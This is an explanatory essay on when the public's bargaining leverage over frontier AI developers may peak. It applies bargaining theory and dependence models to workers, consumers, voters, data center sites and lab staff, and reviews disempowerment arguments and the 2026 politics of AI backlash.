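# When the Public's Bargaining Leverage over Frontier AI Developers Will Peak and Decline

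## What public leverage is and how it can peak

Public leverage over frontier AI developers is the public's ability to change what those companies do by credibly threatening to withhold something they need. Frontier AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general AI models. They need customers, data, legal permission, land, electricity and skilled staff, and they sell to employers who still rely on human workers. Each of these dependencies gives some group of people possible leverage over the developers.

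AI may remove some of the needs that give the public leverage, so timing matters. A developer whose software does its engineers' work has less to fear if they walk out. In 2026 the TUC, the federation of British trade unions, wrote that technology companies, employers and the government want to speed up AI adoption. It argued that they need workers' support "at the ballot box and in the workplace", which gives workers "a window of leverage". A bargaining window is a period in which a group has enough leverage to win terms it could not win later. People who study the question disagree about whether this window is at its widest now, is still opening, or depends less on automation than on votes and law.

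### What each side gets if talks fail

Bargaining theory starts from what each party would have if the two reached no agreement, which economists call the disagreement payoff, or fallback. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, measured each side's gain from a zero point of "no cooperation between the bargainers". He showed that, under a few conditions, two rational parties will settle on the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains. If they can also pay each other money, each side ends up with the same profit above its fallback. His examples included talks between an employer and a union.

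Suppose a developer and the public can produce 100 together, counting money and whatever else either side values, such as safety testing, lower prices or payments to a town. Without an agreement, the developer would have a fallback of 40 and the public 10. An agreement therefore creates a surplus of 50, and splitting it equally gives the developer 65 and the public 35. (An equal split maximizes the product of the two gains, which is 25 × 25, or 625. Moving to 70 and 30 would lower it to 600.) If automation then raises the developer's fallback to 80, and the total and the public's fallback stay the same, the surplus shrinks to 10. An equal split now gives the developer 85 and the public 15, which is less than half of what the public got before.

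The public's own fallback also matters. If a long dispute would leave people with nothing instead of 10, the first bargain comes out at 70 and 30. Muthoo (2000) gives everyday examples in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*. A union with a large strike fund can hold out longer, and so can a firm with a full warehouse. Before the British miners' strike of the 1980s, Margaret Thatcher had the Coal Board build up a year's stock of coal.

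Muthoo also distinguishes between what a party gets while a dispute lasts and what it gets by leaving for good, a distinction that forecasts of automation tend to skip. The option of leaving affects the bargain only if it beats what the party would get by staying, because otherwise the threat to leave is empty. If the 40 and 10 above are what the developer and the public get during a dispute, and automation then lets the developer leave permanently with 60, the bargain stays at 65 and 35. If the developer can leave with 80, the public has to match that, and the split becomes 80 and 20. So proof that a developer could eventually do without some group, at some loss, does not show that the group has lost leverage. That also depends on how well the developer would get through the dispute itself.

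Nash assumed that the parties are equally skilled at bargaining and know each other's preferences fully. Neither assumption holds here, because a developer knows far more about its models and finances than the public does, and it has a single management while the public is made up of millions of people. An equal split therefore probably overstates what the public would get. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) relaxes the first assumption. Its model concerns humans bargaining with AI systems, though Mohseni notes that if AI remains a tool, the argument applies to the people who control it instead. As the stronger side's bargaining power grows, the weaker side's payoff falls towards its fallback, or towards the minimum that keeps it supplying what the stronger side needs. In the example, the public's 35 could shrink towards 10 with both fallbacks unchanged.

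Nash's simple case also assumed that neither side can hurt the other without its consent. Mohseni drops this assumption too, and so finds two sources of leverage: supplying something the other side depends on, and being able to impose costs on it. The discussion of public leverage mostly concerns the first, though a government that bans a model uses both.

When the joint value grows, the public can receive more even as its share falls. Suppose the joint value rises to 500 and the developer's fallback to 400, while the public's fallback stays at 10. The developer then gets 445 and the public gets 55, which is more than the public had before but only 11% of the total, down from 35%. Someone who cares about living standards may call that a good outcome. But the share is a better guide to whether the public can still change what a developer does, because the developer now risks a fifth of the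 total by refusing to deal, down from three fifths.

### The five sources

| Source | What people would withhold | How the pressure reaches the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Labor, and cooperation with AI systems on the job | Through employers, who are the developer's customers |
| Consumers and data producers | Custom, and the text, code, ratings and clicks that models learn from | Directly |
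| Regulatory consent | Votes for governments that let developers build and sell AI | Through governments |
| Data center sites | Land, power, water and local permits | Directly, or through local authorities and utilities |
| Laboratory staff | Research and engineering work | Directly |

A nurse or an insurance clerk has no contract with OpenAI. If clerks refuse to work with a new system, or win a clause that limits it, this affects their employer first, and the developer loses a sale later. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* accordingly focuses on the workplace and argues that workers need countervailing power as employers deploy AI. This indirect pressure works only if the employer needs the workers and the developer needs the employer, but it can work. According to the TUC, Britain's National Health Service may drop its contracts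 with Palantir, a data-analysis company, after workers and the public mobilized against them.

Data producers have more direct contact with the companies, often without noticing it. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) defines data leverage as the power people have because computing technologies depend on data they generate. A group exerts it by harming a company's technology or helping a competitor's, or by threatening to do so. The simplest method is a data strike, in which people stop supplying data or delete what they have supplied. Data producers also include people who don't use a company's products. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) predicts that people will stop contributing to open science and free software if it becomes clear that public information strengthens private capital more than it serves the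 public.

Regulatory consent is the permission, active or tacit, that governments answerable to voters give developers to build and sell AI. It also depends on two links, governments' accountability to voters and their leverage over developers. RadicalxChange's *Three Pathways to Distributed Power in the AI Economy* calls the leverage of accountable states over AI "unclear" and expects states that control leading models to have trouble staying accountable to their citizens.

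Sites are the most local source of leverage, since a county can refuse a building permit without consulting higher levels of government. It is less clear whether a community keeps that leverage after construction, but the oil and mining industries offer a precedent in the obsolescing bargain, in which a host gains leverage once an investor has sunk money into assets it cannot move. Laboratory staff are the smallest group and the closest to the decisions.

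### Popularity, rights and influence

Public discontent is not the same as leverage. It makes people more likely to withhold their money or data from a developer, but often they don't. The TUC reports that seven in ten people in Britain worry about the economic effects of AI, but a developer loses no revenue from worried people who keep paying for a subscription. Vincent and colleagues cite a survey in which half of the respondents were interested in changing or ending their use of a company's products in protest, and 30% were already doing so. They also cite research on people who left the dating app Grindr, which found that most of those who deleted the app from their phones never tried to close their account or erase their data.

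Legal rights can also outlast leverage. Schmalz, Ludwig and Webster (2018), in *The Power Resources Approach*, use the term institutional power for rights and procedures fixed in law, which workers can rely on even when their economic position and their organizations have weakened. A right may also give people little leverage. European and Californian law lets people delete personal data, but a model already trained on the data keeps what it learned unless someone forces the company to retrain or delete the model. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered one company to destroy facial recognition models and the customer photos used to develop them. Without such orders, a data strike that relies on the right to delete has little effect on existing models.

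The public can have leverage without visibly using it. *Power-Dependence Relations* (Emerson 1962), a founding text of the sociology of power, treats power as a potential that shows only when one party makes a demand that the other would rather refuse. A group that asks for nothing may therefore have a great deal of leverage. Nor does a developer doing what the public wants prove that the public has leverage, since the developer may have wanted the same thing.

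### Dependence and capacity to act

Emerson's central claim is that the power of A over B equals the dependence of B on A. B's dependence rises with how much B cares about what A can provide, and falls as B finds the same thing elsewhere. He illustrates this with two children who have only each other to play with. When a third child arrives and befriends one of them, that one gradually comes to dominate the other. Similarly, when an AI system can do the work that a group sells to an AI developer, the developer depends less on the group, and the group loses power over the developer.

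A developer's dependence on a group can be measured as the share of its expected gains that it would lose if the group withheld what it supplies. In the Nash example, suppose the developer's gains before any concession are the whole 100. Without the public it would have 40, so its dependence on the public is 0.60. Once automation has raised that fallback to 80, its dependence is 0.20. Dependence also caps the developer's concessions, at 60 in the first case and 20 in the second, however well the public bargains.

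The Nash example assumes that the public would actually withhold, which is usually the weak point. Capacity to act is the probability that a group would withhold what it supplies, together and for long enough to matter. Ibsen's *Associational power resources* traces workers' power to their ability to create "unity of action" when they face employers or governments. That ability can decline for reasons unrelated to technology. Schmalz and colleagues report that between 1980 and 2000, the share of workers in unions fell from 20.9% to 11.9% in the United States and from 18.3% to 7% in France.

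A simple way to combine the two is to multiply them:

leverage = dependence × capacity to act

With dependence at 0.60 and capacity at 0.10, the product is 0.06, so a developer that weighs its risks coolly should treat the threat as an expected loss of 6% of its gains. The public's share in the Nash example shrinks in the same way. Suppose the public has a one-in-ten chance of withholding, and that otherwise the developer keeps all 100 and the public gets nothing. The expected fallbacks are then 94 for the developer and 1 for the public. Splitting the remaining 5 equally gives the public 3.5, a tenth of the 35 it would get if its threat were certain.

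In labor research, Schmalz and colleagues similarly distinguish structural power, which comes from workers' position in the economy, from associational power, which comes from organization. They write that strong organization can partly make up for a weak position but cannot fully replace structural power. The same is true when dependence and capacity are multiplied, since doubling capacity offsets a halving of dependence, but no amount of capacity helps once dependence is zero.

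American technology workers show why it helps to distinguish capacity from dependence. Mitbestimmungsportal's *US tech workers push back against AI and Big Tech* describes them speaking out and joining unions, following an earlier backlash against data centers. Jacobin's *Tech Workers' Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026) argues that their leverage has eroded, especially because of AI. Both can be right, because workers' capacity to act may be growing from a low base while employers' dependence on them falls faster.

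### When the product peaks

If dependence only fell and capacity never changed, leverage would be highest at the start and there would be no peak to look for. A later peak needs something that grows, and the obvious candidate is organization: people notice what is happening, join unions, coordinate boycotts and elect different officials. Leverage then rises for as long as capacity grows by a larger proportion than dependence shrinks. Write L for leverage, D for dependence and C for capacity, with a prime for the rate of change. Since L = D × C,

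L′/L = D′/D + C′/C

and the peak comes where the right-hand side passes from positive to negative, that is, where capacity grows at exactly the proportional rate at which dependence shrinks. Over yearly steps the arithmetic is slightly harsher, because making up for a 20% fall takes a 25% rise.

The following numbers are invented. Dependence starts at 0.60, and capacity climbs from 0.10 to 0.22 and then stalls.

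| Year | Capacity | Dependence, falling 20% a year | Leverage | Dependence, falling 5% a year | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.600 | 0.060 | 0.600 | 0.060 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.480 | 0.072 | 0.570 | 0.086 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.384 | **0.077** | 0.542 | 0.108 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.307 | 0.068 | 0.514 | **0.113** |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.246 | 0.054 | 0.489 | 0.108 |

Leverage peaks in year 2 with fast automation and in year 3 with slow automation, where the peak is almost 50% higher. In the fast case, leverage rises for two years even as developers' dependence on people falls by more than a third, so falling dependence does not prove that leverage has peaked. The group in the fast case is best organized in year 3, a year after its leverage peaks, so waiting until everyone had joined would have been a mistake. But a group that settles earlier still faces the commitment problem, which is the difficulty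 of believing a promise from someone who will later be strong enough to break it.

In the slow case, automation has little effect on when leverage peaks. Leverage starts to fall in year 4 because organizing has stopped. If capacity had grown by another 10% that year, leverage would have kept rising. So two people can agree on every forecast of AI progress and still disagree about when leverage will peak, because they expect different things from unions, consumers and voters.

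A developer's dependence on the public does not have to fall from the start either. Emerson's first variable is how much is at stake, and a developer that has borrowed heavily and signed up millions of subscribers has more to lose from a boycott than it had as a small laboratory. If the stakes grow faster than the developer's alternatives, dependence rises for a while and leverage peaks later.

### Where the arithmetic misleads

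The product is only an illustration. Nobody has estimated it, and its two factors are not independent. Layoffs, for example, may push people to organize, or they may empty the strike fund. The five sources also can't be added up to get a total, because the losses overlap. A developer that would lose 60% of its gains without workers and 70% without electricity would not lose 130% without both.

The sources of leverage can also fail together. People who lose their wages have less to spend, so they lose influence as consumers too. Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, sets out a bleak version of this argument, in which a shrinking group of capital owners supplies the demand that the economy needs. Welfare payments would not restore everyone else's leverage, because whoever pays them could stop. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) extends the argument to government. A state that raises most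 of its revenue from AI capital would resemble a rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil rather than on taxes from its people's work. It would therefore have less reason to look after its citizens. These arguments concern an economy in which AI has displaced most human work. Leicht considers that distant and expects existing institutions to hold up for some time even then. In the nearer term, the sources may move in opposite directions, because people who have lost bargaining power at work can still vote and have a new reason to do so.

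The public consists of many groups that want different things. *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that many American unions see reasons to back the AI industry despite predictions of heavy job losses. Even groups with the same aims can undercut one another. Mohseni proves that if the stronger side can buy what it needs from any of several identical suppliers, each supplier gets only what it would have had without a deal, however badly the stronger side needs the input. Ten towns that could each host the same data center are in this position unless they agree on terms beforehand. But a small group that controls something irreplaceable can keep its leverage almost until the end, and how everyone else fares then depends on how that group treats them.

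Finally, leverage is hard to observe because a threat can matter even if nobody carries it out. Muthoo repeats an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which union leaders want $2 an hour but expect an offer of $1.60. They stir up their members until they would lose their own positions by accepting less. Management now faces the threat of a strike that the leaders could not call off, and it may pay the $2. An observer would then see a raise but no strike. The tactic fails if the leaders can easily back down, and it can end in deadlock if both sides use it. A similar unexecuted threat may lie behind OpenAI's talk of a shorter working week, which the TUC takes as a sign that Silicon Valley fears the public is turning against it. But the talk may equally be ordinary publicity, since a company that felt no pressure could easily have made the same promise.

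## The case that leverage is at its peak now

Since 2025 several writers have argued that AI will take away much of the influence that ordinary people have today. They write mostly about governments, employers and owners of capital, with AI developers as one powerful group among several. But workers and voters reach developers largely through employers and governments, so the argument applies to developers too. It has five premises:

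1. Powerful people and organizations treat everyone else well largely because they need their work, taxes and compliance.
2. AI can replace that work in more and more fields.
3. The powerful therefore need other people less.
4. Ordinary people's economic and political influence falls along with that need.
5. Influence lost in this way is very hard to regain.

If all five hold, people should win whatever terms they want before the fall.

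The writers differ on how leverage will fall and who will end up in charge. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that once states and companies earn their money from AI, they will lose the incentive to invest in people and will stop doing so. The title echoes the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) warns that humanity as a whole may lose control. People steer the economy, culture and the state partly by voting and buying, and partly because none of these can run without them, and the paper argues that AI weakens both kinds of control.

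Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a future in which a small human elite holds nearly all the power. He presents it as a "tail risk", an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. Borretti's essay *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* gives the most compact version of the argument. He writes that people today can "veto the political order by withdrawing their contribution to it", and that AI would end that veto.

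### Being needed

Drago and Laine argue that powerful actors care about people because people bring in taxes or profits and can remove them from power by voting or revolting, not "out of the goodness of their heart". Technology companies gave engineers free meals and laundry because engineers were scarce. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told 80,000 Hours in January 2026 that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries "because they've needed us". Carvalho adds that European elites of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries shared wealth and power out of fear, because unrest threatened their safety and their factories.

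Culture, law and conscience also restrain the powerful, and Norway has remained a generous democracy despite its large oil income. Drago and Laine reply that Norway had strong institutions before it found oil, and that incentives tend to outweigh these restraints in the long run because states have to compete. They cite an example from *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 paper by MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of charioteers could fight with it, and they dominated everyone else. Iron later made it possible to arm whole infantries, and power and wealth spread more widely.

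The Soviet Union is a harder case, because it needed an educated industrial workforce and gave it almost no say. Borretti thinks that censorship and surveillance kept Soviet workers from coordinating. He therefore adds a second condition:

power ⇔ (violence or work) and coordination

The arrow means "if and only if". The formula resembles the product of dependence and capacity to act. It also weakens the first premise, since being needed seems necessary but not sufficient for people without weapons to have influence. Recent events can't settle the matter, because no government has yet stopped needing its population.

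### Replacing thought as well as muscle

Two centuries of automation have not caused lasting mass unemployment, but Carvalho thinks AI may break the pattern. Earlier machines took over heavy manual work, which humans do rather badly, and displaced workers moved up to jobs that required more thinking. This time there may be "no more rungs left on the cognitive ladder". In January 2025 his evidence included OpenAI's o1 model, which outperformed 89% of human coders on competitive tasks. AI systems have since far surpassed o1, which supports his premise for work done on a computer. The evidence is weaker for physical work, and Drago and Laine expect robotics to delay the wider transformation.

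Economists object that people can always earn something by doing whatever they are least bad at, even if AI does everything better. Duvenaud accepts the logic but thinks the trouble of employing people will outweigh the gain. He points out that employers don't want to hire twelve-year-olds, even for a dollar an hour.

Borretti's argument doesn't depend on mass unemployment. He uses the economist Alex Imas's forecast that displaced workers will move into care, teaching, hospitality and the arts, where customers pay for a human presence. Borretti argues that they would have jobs but no leverage: "If all the podcasters in the world go on strike, what happens? Nothing." The podcaster example favors his argument, because Imas's list also includes nurses and childcare workers, and a nurses' strike can close hospital wards. Such workers would keep some leverage, but more over hospitals than over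 the companies that sell hospitals software.

AI could also overtake people without improving. Carvalho describes a student who hears that Google DeepMind's coding system, once level with the median contestant in programming competitions, now beats 85% of contestants. The student then has less reason to learn to code. If many students decide not to learn, the same system might beat 95% of the next cohort. Firms then adopt it more widely, and even fewer students learn to code. The 95% figure is hypothetical, but this feedback loop could reduce employers' need for people faster than forecasts of AI capability suggest.

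### Wages, customers and taxes

Wages can rise even as the labor share, the part of national income that employees receive as wages and benefits, falls. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that the labor share in all twelve industrialized economies it covers is above the level at which wages would be highest. A technology that lowered the share would therefore raise wages, because each worker would have more productive capital to work with. In a competitive market, the wage roughly measures what an employer loses when one worker leaves, so a falling labor share doesn't by itself show that workers have lost leverage over their employers.

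This result assumes competition, and Carvalho fears the opposite. A firm that has dismissed much of its staff and rebuilt itself around AI can't easily go back. Its AI supplier can then raise prices and capture much of the firm's profit, which economists call hold-up. Hold-up would weaken workers' indirect pressure on AI developers, because their employer could no longer credibly threaten to cancel its contract. Wage figures would not show this. Carvalho thinks the danger shrinks if advanced AI proves cheap to build, which he considered more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025.

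The powerful also need people as customers and taxpayers. Drago and Laine expect companies to rely on ordinary consumers for a short time before trading mostly with one another, with states and with the very rich. Carvalho imagines a wealthy family that owns a car factory. Today the family sells cars, pays taxes and hires cooks and gardeners. With advanced AI, it could convert the factory to make robots that grow its food and run its household. The family would then sell nothing, and the state would have no transactions to tax.

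That economy is a long way off, but Drago and Laine also propose an indicator that people can track now. In 2022 the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, got 11.5% of its revenue from corporate taxes. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia 75%. By this measure the curse had not taken hold in 2022, but Drago and Laine would conclude that it was doing so if rich countries' reliance on taxes from AI and other companies grew towards those levels.

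### Votes and capital without work

People might keep their influence after the powerful stop needing their work. *How to Count AIs* (2026) simply asserts that humans will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, argues on economic grounds that humans as a group would stay in charge. Humans own the capital, he reasons, so if wages disappear, income will flow to human owners. If AI systems ever earned substantial incomes of their own, governments could tax them at more than 50% and give people the proceeds.

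Davidson's objection is a good reply to Kulveit and colleagues, but it does little to show that the public would keep its leverage, so it doesn't rule out Carvalho's scenario. Davidson himself expects economic power to become much more concentrated, because only a small fraction of people own significant capital. Someone with no job and no shares gains no leverage from the shareholders being human.

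Voting is a stronger objection to this argument, since people don't need a job to vote. Defenders reply that governments would begin to see voters as a cost. Duvenaud expects many people living on a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, to become full-time activists because politics would be their only way to get more. Governments would then have a reason to limit their say. Carvalho expects governments that lose income tax revenue to make a deal with the AI industry, giving the industry power over public spending.

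Carvalho also thinks that AI companies could stage the equivalent of a national strike by cutting a country off from their systems. In the Nash example, this would lower the public's fallback while automation raised the developer's. These are all predictions about states that no longer depend on their people's work, and the evidence from oil states, the closest existing cases, is mixed.

### What would make the loss permanent

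The case for urgency depends on the fifth premise. If people could regain lost influence, waiting would leave them with bad terms for some years, but they would know better what to ask for. Davidson argues similarly that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it, and that they could use powerful AI to help them respond.

Davidson's argument is in tension with his other objection. If all humans were losing power, everyone would have a strong reason to reverse the process, but he finds it much more plausible that some would stay powerful. In that case, the people best placed to reverse the process would be the ones who benefit from it.

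Some of the proposed mechanisms make recovery harder without ruling it out. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), deeper automation concentrates wealth further and faster, which leaves less time to intervene while it is still easy. This result is partly built into the model, which ties concentration to capital's share of income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another. For example, people who lose their wages depend more on the state just as AI gives it less reason to serve them. This makes it difficult to fix any one of these losses alone, but voters could still interrupt the cycle as long as elections decide who governs.

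Institutions could also stop responding to the public. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that institutions will treat human judgment as a slow, expensive step and remove it, until nobody can contest their decisions. Something similar happened with Australia's automated welfare-debt scheme. According to *The Chancellor Trap* (2026), debt notices were presumed correct, and poor recipients found it practically impossible to challenge them. Complaints that would have brought down a manual system didn't reach the cabinet. The scale of the injustice eventually forced a Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry. Automation delayed the correction but didn't prevent it, and recipients were badly harmed in the meantime.

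Losing the ability to coordinate would be more serious, because people need it to recover anything else they lose. Carvalho cites research showing that local governments in China respond to unrest by buying AI facial recognition, and that these purchases quell it. That evidence comes from a state that already had few checks on its power, but democracies may face subtler forms of suppression. Duvenaud worries that governments will keep fully obedient AI for themselves and leave citizens with versions that won't help them organize an effective protest.

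*Polarization by Design* (2025) models an elite that needs majority approval and can use AI to persuade people easily. The elite gains by keeping the public divided, because a divided public is easier to sway later. With two competing elites, the result can reverse, since each may promote unity to lock in its own position. Political competition may therefore protect the public's ability to act together, though it doesn't always do so in the model.

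The public's check on the use of force is the leverage it is most likely to lose permanently. Rulers today depend on police who may stand aside and soldiers who may mutiny, and Borretti counts both possibilities among the public's sources of leverage. Replacing police and soldiers with machines that follow orders would remove that check. Drago and Laine argue that AI surveillance would detect nearly all threats to a regime, and that cheap autonomous drones could defeat an armed uprising. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that automated militaries could also make coups more likely, because insiders or hackers might seize the systems that control them.

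Duvenaud expects people's influence to decline slowly until much of the military is automated, and then to disappear quickly, perhaps in a coup. If he is right, people would have less time to respond than Davidson assumes.

But even if AI replaces clerks and programmers, governments would have to decide separately to automate their armies, and voters could oppose that decision while they still had influence. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for leaving out this kind of resistance. He writes that their feedback loops only ever make the danger worse, although conflict and organized opposition have often redirected technologies in the past. He expects that anticipation of advanced AI could cause a social upheaval before the technology arrives.

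Jedlička offers his historical parallels as possibilities rather than predictions, so they don't show that resistance would succeed. Duvenaud responds to such hopes by arguing that people can see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate, as they did before the First World War. He mainly hopes that AI systems loyal to their users will help people see what is happening and keep their governments in check. The fifth premise is therefore strong if governments automate force before the public can stop them, and much weaker if they don't.

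### Order and date

The argument gives a rough order of events. AI takes over work done on computers first and physical work later, as robots improve. States come to rely on taxes from companies, and the public's loss of leverage becomes hardest to reverse once states no longer need human soldiers and police.

The argument doesn't establish when the public will lose leverage. Kulveit and colleagues give no date. Carvalho calls the timing "unpredictable", though in January 2025 he reported an expectation that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs as well as any human across a wide range of cognitive tasks, would arrive in under five years. Drago and Laine expect slower progress than *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI systems begin improving themselves rapidly in 2027. Each date comes from a forecast of automation. If a forecaster moved the arrival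 of general AI from 2029 to 2039, the expected loss of leverage would come later too, but the argument's five premises would stay the same.

The premises mostly explain why dependence falls. They don't show that organizing has stalled or can't keep up, so we couldn't tell when leverage peaks even with a perfect automation forecast.

Borretti also gives a reason to expect a later peak. Services make up about 80% of the French economy, he notes, yet strikes in the remaining 20% can still paralyze the country. Office workers benefit from the leverage of truck drivers and dock workers. On this view, much of the public's leverage could survive the automation of office work until machines take over physical work too. Borretti dislikes how hard this argument is to disprove, since a country could look safely democratic until AI replaced its last essential workers.

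Acting early can be justified even if leverage will peak late or the timing is uncertain. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* urges countries to tax the use of AI "before governments lose all incentives to do so". Carvalho wants stronger competition policy, and some legislators chosen by lot, before special interests become entrenched and while nobody knows who will benefit from AI.

Drago and Laine, however, give a reason to doubt that terms settled now would last. They distrust welfare states that autocrats build under threat of revolt, because the regime can return to repression later. An AI developer's concessions would face the same commitment problem. Drago and Laine therefore want people to build technologies that keep them economically useful, so that they still have something to withhold. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly aims for an economic arrangement that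 would give people leverage like workers' present power to withhold their labor.

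## The case that leverage will peak later

In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, published in May 2026 by his research group Free Systems, the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall argues that Americans are anxious about AI but have not organized against it, and that they will if it takes their jobs. If he is right, the public's capacity to act is still low and its leverage has yet to peak. Writers who expect leverage to fall soon mostly focus instead on what powerful organizations will stop needing. Others who expect a later peak think it will follow a financial crash in the AI industry, when developers would be short of money and political allies.

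### Anxiety without backlash

In May 2026, Hall saw little "backlash", by which he means hostility that has turned into concrete demands for punitive policies. AI was not among the twenty issues that Americans ranked as most important. Hall used AI agents to collect three years of state bills on AI. Most of the bills dealt with narrow matters such as child safety, schools, workplace surveillance and automated hiring, and none addressed job displacement on the scale that AI executives were predicting. Democrats and Republicans agreed on regulating AI when poll questions were vague, but disagreed on specific economic measures.

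Hall's explanation is that AI had not yet cost many people their jobs. The unemployment rate for recent graduates had overtaken the rate for all workers, but that happened in late 2018, four years before ChatGPT. He thinks political action follows disruption, and he says every major American economic policy of the modern era came after the shock it was meant to address.

Hall also argues that people who need a social contract have to apply pressure to get one. Franklin Roosevelt's advisers designed the New Deal under pressure from sit-down strikes, the populist senator Huey Long and the Townsend movement, which campaigned for old-age pensions. The British welfare state followed wartime mobilization and mass union organization. He therefore treats the redistribution plans that OpenAI and Anthropic have published as a settlement offer in a negotiation that hasn't begun.

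These examples support his claim about organizing, but none of them shows a group winning its terms after the economy had stopped needing it. The sit-down strikers could halt production because the factories needed them, and wartime Britain needed soldiers and munitions workers.

### The two-point threshold

Hall predicts that real backlash will start if US unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and there is a clear public narrative that AI is to blame. He calls the number "obviously arbitrary" and says he is speculating, but he gives a reason for it. Recent estimates suggest that when unemployment rises by one point, the president's party loses about one point of vote share. A two-point rise before 2028 could therefore reduce the Republican candidate's share by two points, enough to have turned Donald Trump's 2024 victory into a defeat. A rise of five or six points, as in the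 Great Recession, would probably lead to a crushing defeat for the party. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has warned of unemployment between 10% and 20%, which is far outside the range of the data.

A two-point loss in the vote has to include voters who have not lost their jobs. Hall cites the economist George Stigler, who observed in 1973 that economic downturns move far more votes than the number of people directly hurt can explain. Later work by Ansolabehere, Meredith and Snowberg suggests this is because voters judge the national economy partly by how people like themselves are doing, so an accountant with a secure job may change her vote because her neighbors have been laid off.

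The estimates come from a period when unemployment usually rose as the economy shrank. In Hall's scenario of "jobless prosperity", the economy booms while people lose work, and he admits that the estimated relationship may not hold in that case. Voters might punish the government less because incomes and share prices are rising, or more because they can see others getting rich.

A lost election hurts the president's party, but a developer has reason to make concessions only if the winners are likely to restrict it. The industry has tried to make restrictions less likely by backing both parties. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that Leading the Future, a political network funded by Silicon Valley investors and an OpenAI co-founder, started with about $100 million and supported candidates from both.

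Hall doesn't predict that unemployment will reach the threshold, or when. He cites a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute in which economists expected unemployment of around 5%, and only 6% in 2030 even if AI progressed rapidly. The rate was 4.0% in November 2026, so the rapid scenario would only just produce a two-point rise.

### What has happened since May 2026

Hall's trigger has not occurred. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), unemployment was half a percentage point lower in November than a year earlier. But Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, attributes the latest decline to people leaving the labor force, which shrank by 1 million over the year.

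That exposes a weakness in the threshold, because the unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work. In a labor force of 1,000 people with 40 unemployed, the rate is 4%. If AI displaces another 20 and they all look for new jobs, the rate rises to 6% and meets Hall's threshold. If those 20 stop looking for work instead, it rises to only 4.1%. There is little sign yet of hidden displacement on that scale. In November, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted only 328,000 people who had stopped looking because they believed there were no jobs for them, down from October.

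Hall's claim that voters care little about AI has also held up. Mills reports a post-election poll in which AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran ranked highest in October.

Hall's claim that politicians had no radical agenda was out of date within weeks. On June 18, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office announced a bill to give the public half ownership of the largest American AI companies. In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison and that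 the bill "faces long odds" in Congress. Hall had doubted that Sanders's ideas were concrete or viable. By December they were concrete, but he still had reason to doubt that they were viable.

One bill in the House of Representatives is harder to reconcile with Hall's view that politics only reacts. Fortune (2026) reported that it would tax either the tokens that AI models process or the revenue from AI services, whichever raised more. The rates would start at 2% and 3% while unemployment is 5% or less, and rise with unemployment. Hall had recommended "self-activating triggers", commitments that take effect only once job losses reach a measured level, and legislators drafted one before any jobs crisis. They have not passed it, though, and Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, said after the midterms that policymakers still had no robust set of answers on jobs.

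The midterms are the strongest evidence that people can mobilize sooner than Hall expected. Voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot contests, and Mills quotes a Stanford law professor who saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) cites a count of more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races in which Democrats ran ads against technology companies or data centers. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) concludes that opposition to data centers helped decide key races.

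This is compatible with a poll that puts AI last. Voters can dislike an industry without basing their vote for senator on it, and candidates may attack it because they lose few votes by doing so. But an issue that ranks last is easy for a legislator to drop after the election. Hall had set data centers aside as only one part of AI, and cited an argument that much of the opposition was ordinary resistance to local building. Even so, the votes meet his definition of backlash, at least locally, and they came while unemployment was falling. Job losses may still be necessary for a national movement, but people have evidently found other reasons to act. That weakens the case for his threshold and supports his broader view that the public's capacity to act is still growing.

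### After a crash

Remmelt, who coordinates research on stopping or pausing AI at AI Safety Camp, a training program, expects the best opportunity to come from an AI market crash. In *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* (2025), he argues that a crash would leave developers without funds and their executives too distracted to resist new restrictions. He also expects journalists to turn on companies they had admired and the public to be angry about the wasted money. He wants campaigners to start building a coalition before the crash, because a broad movement takes years to organize and the opportunity might be short.

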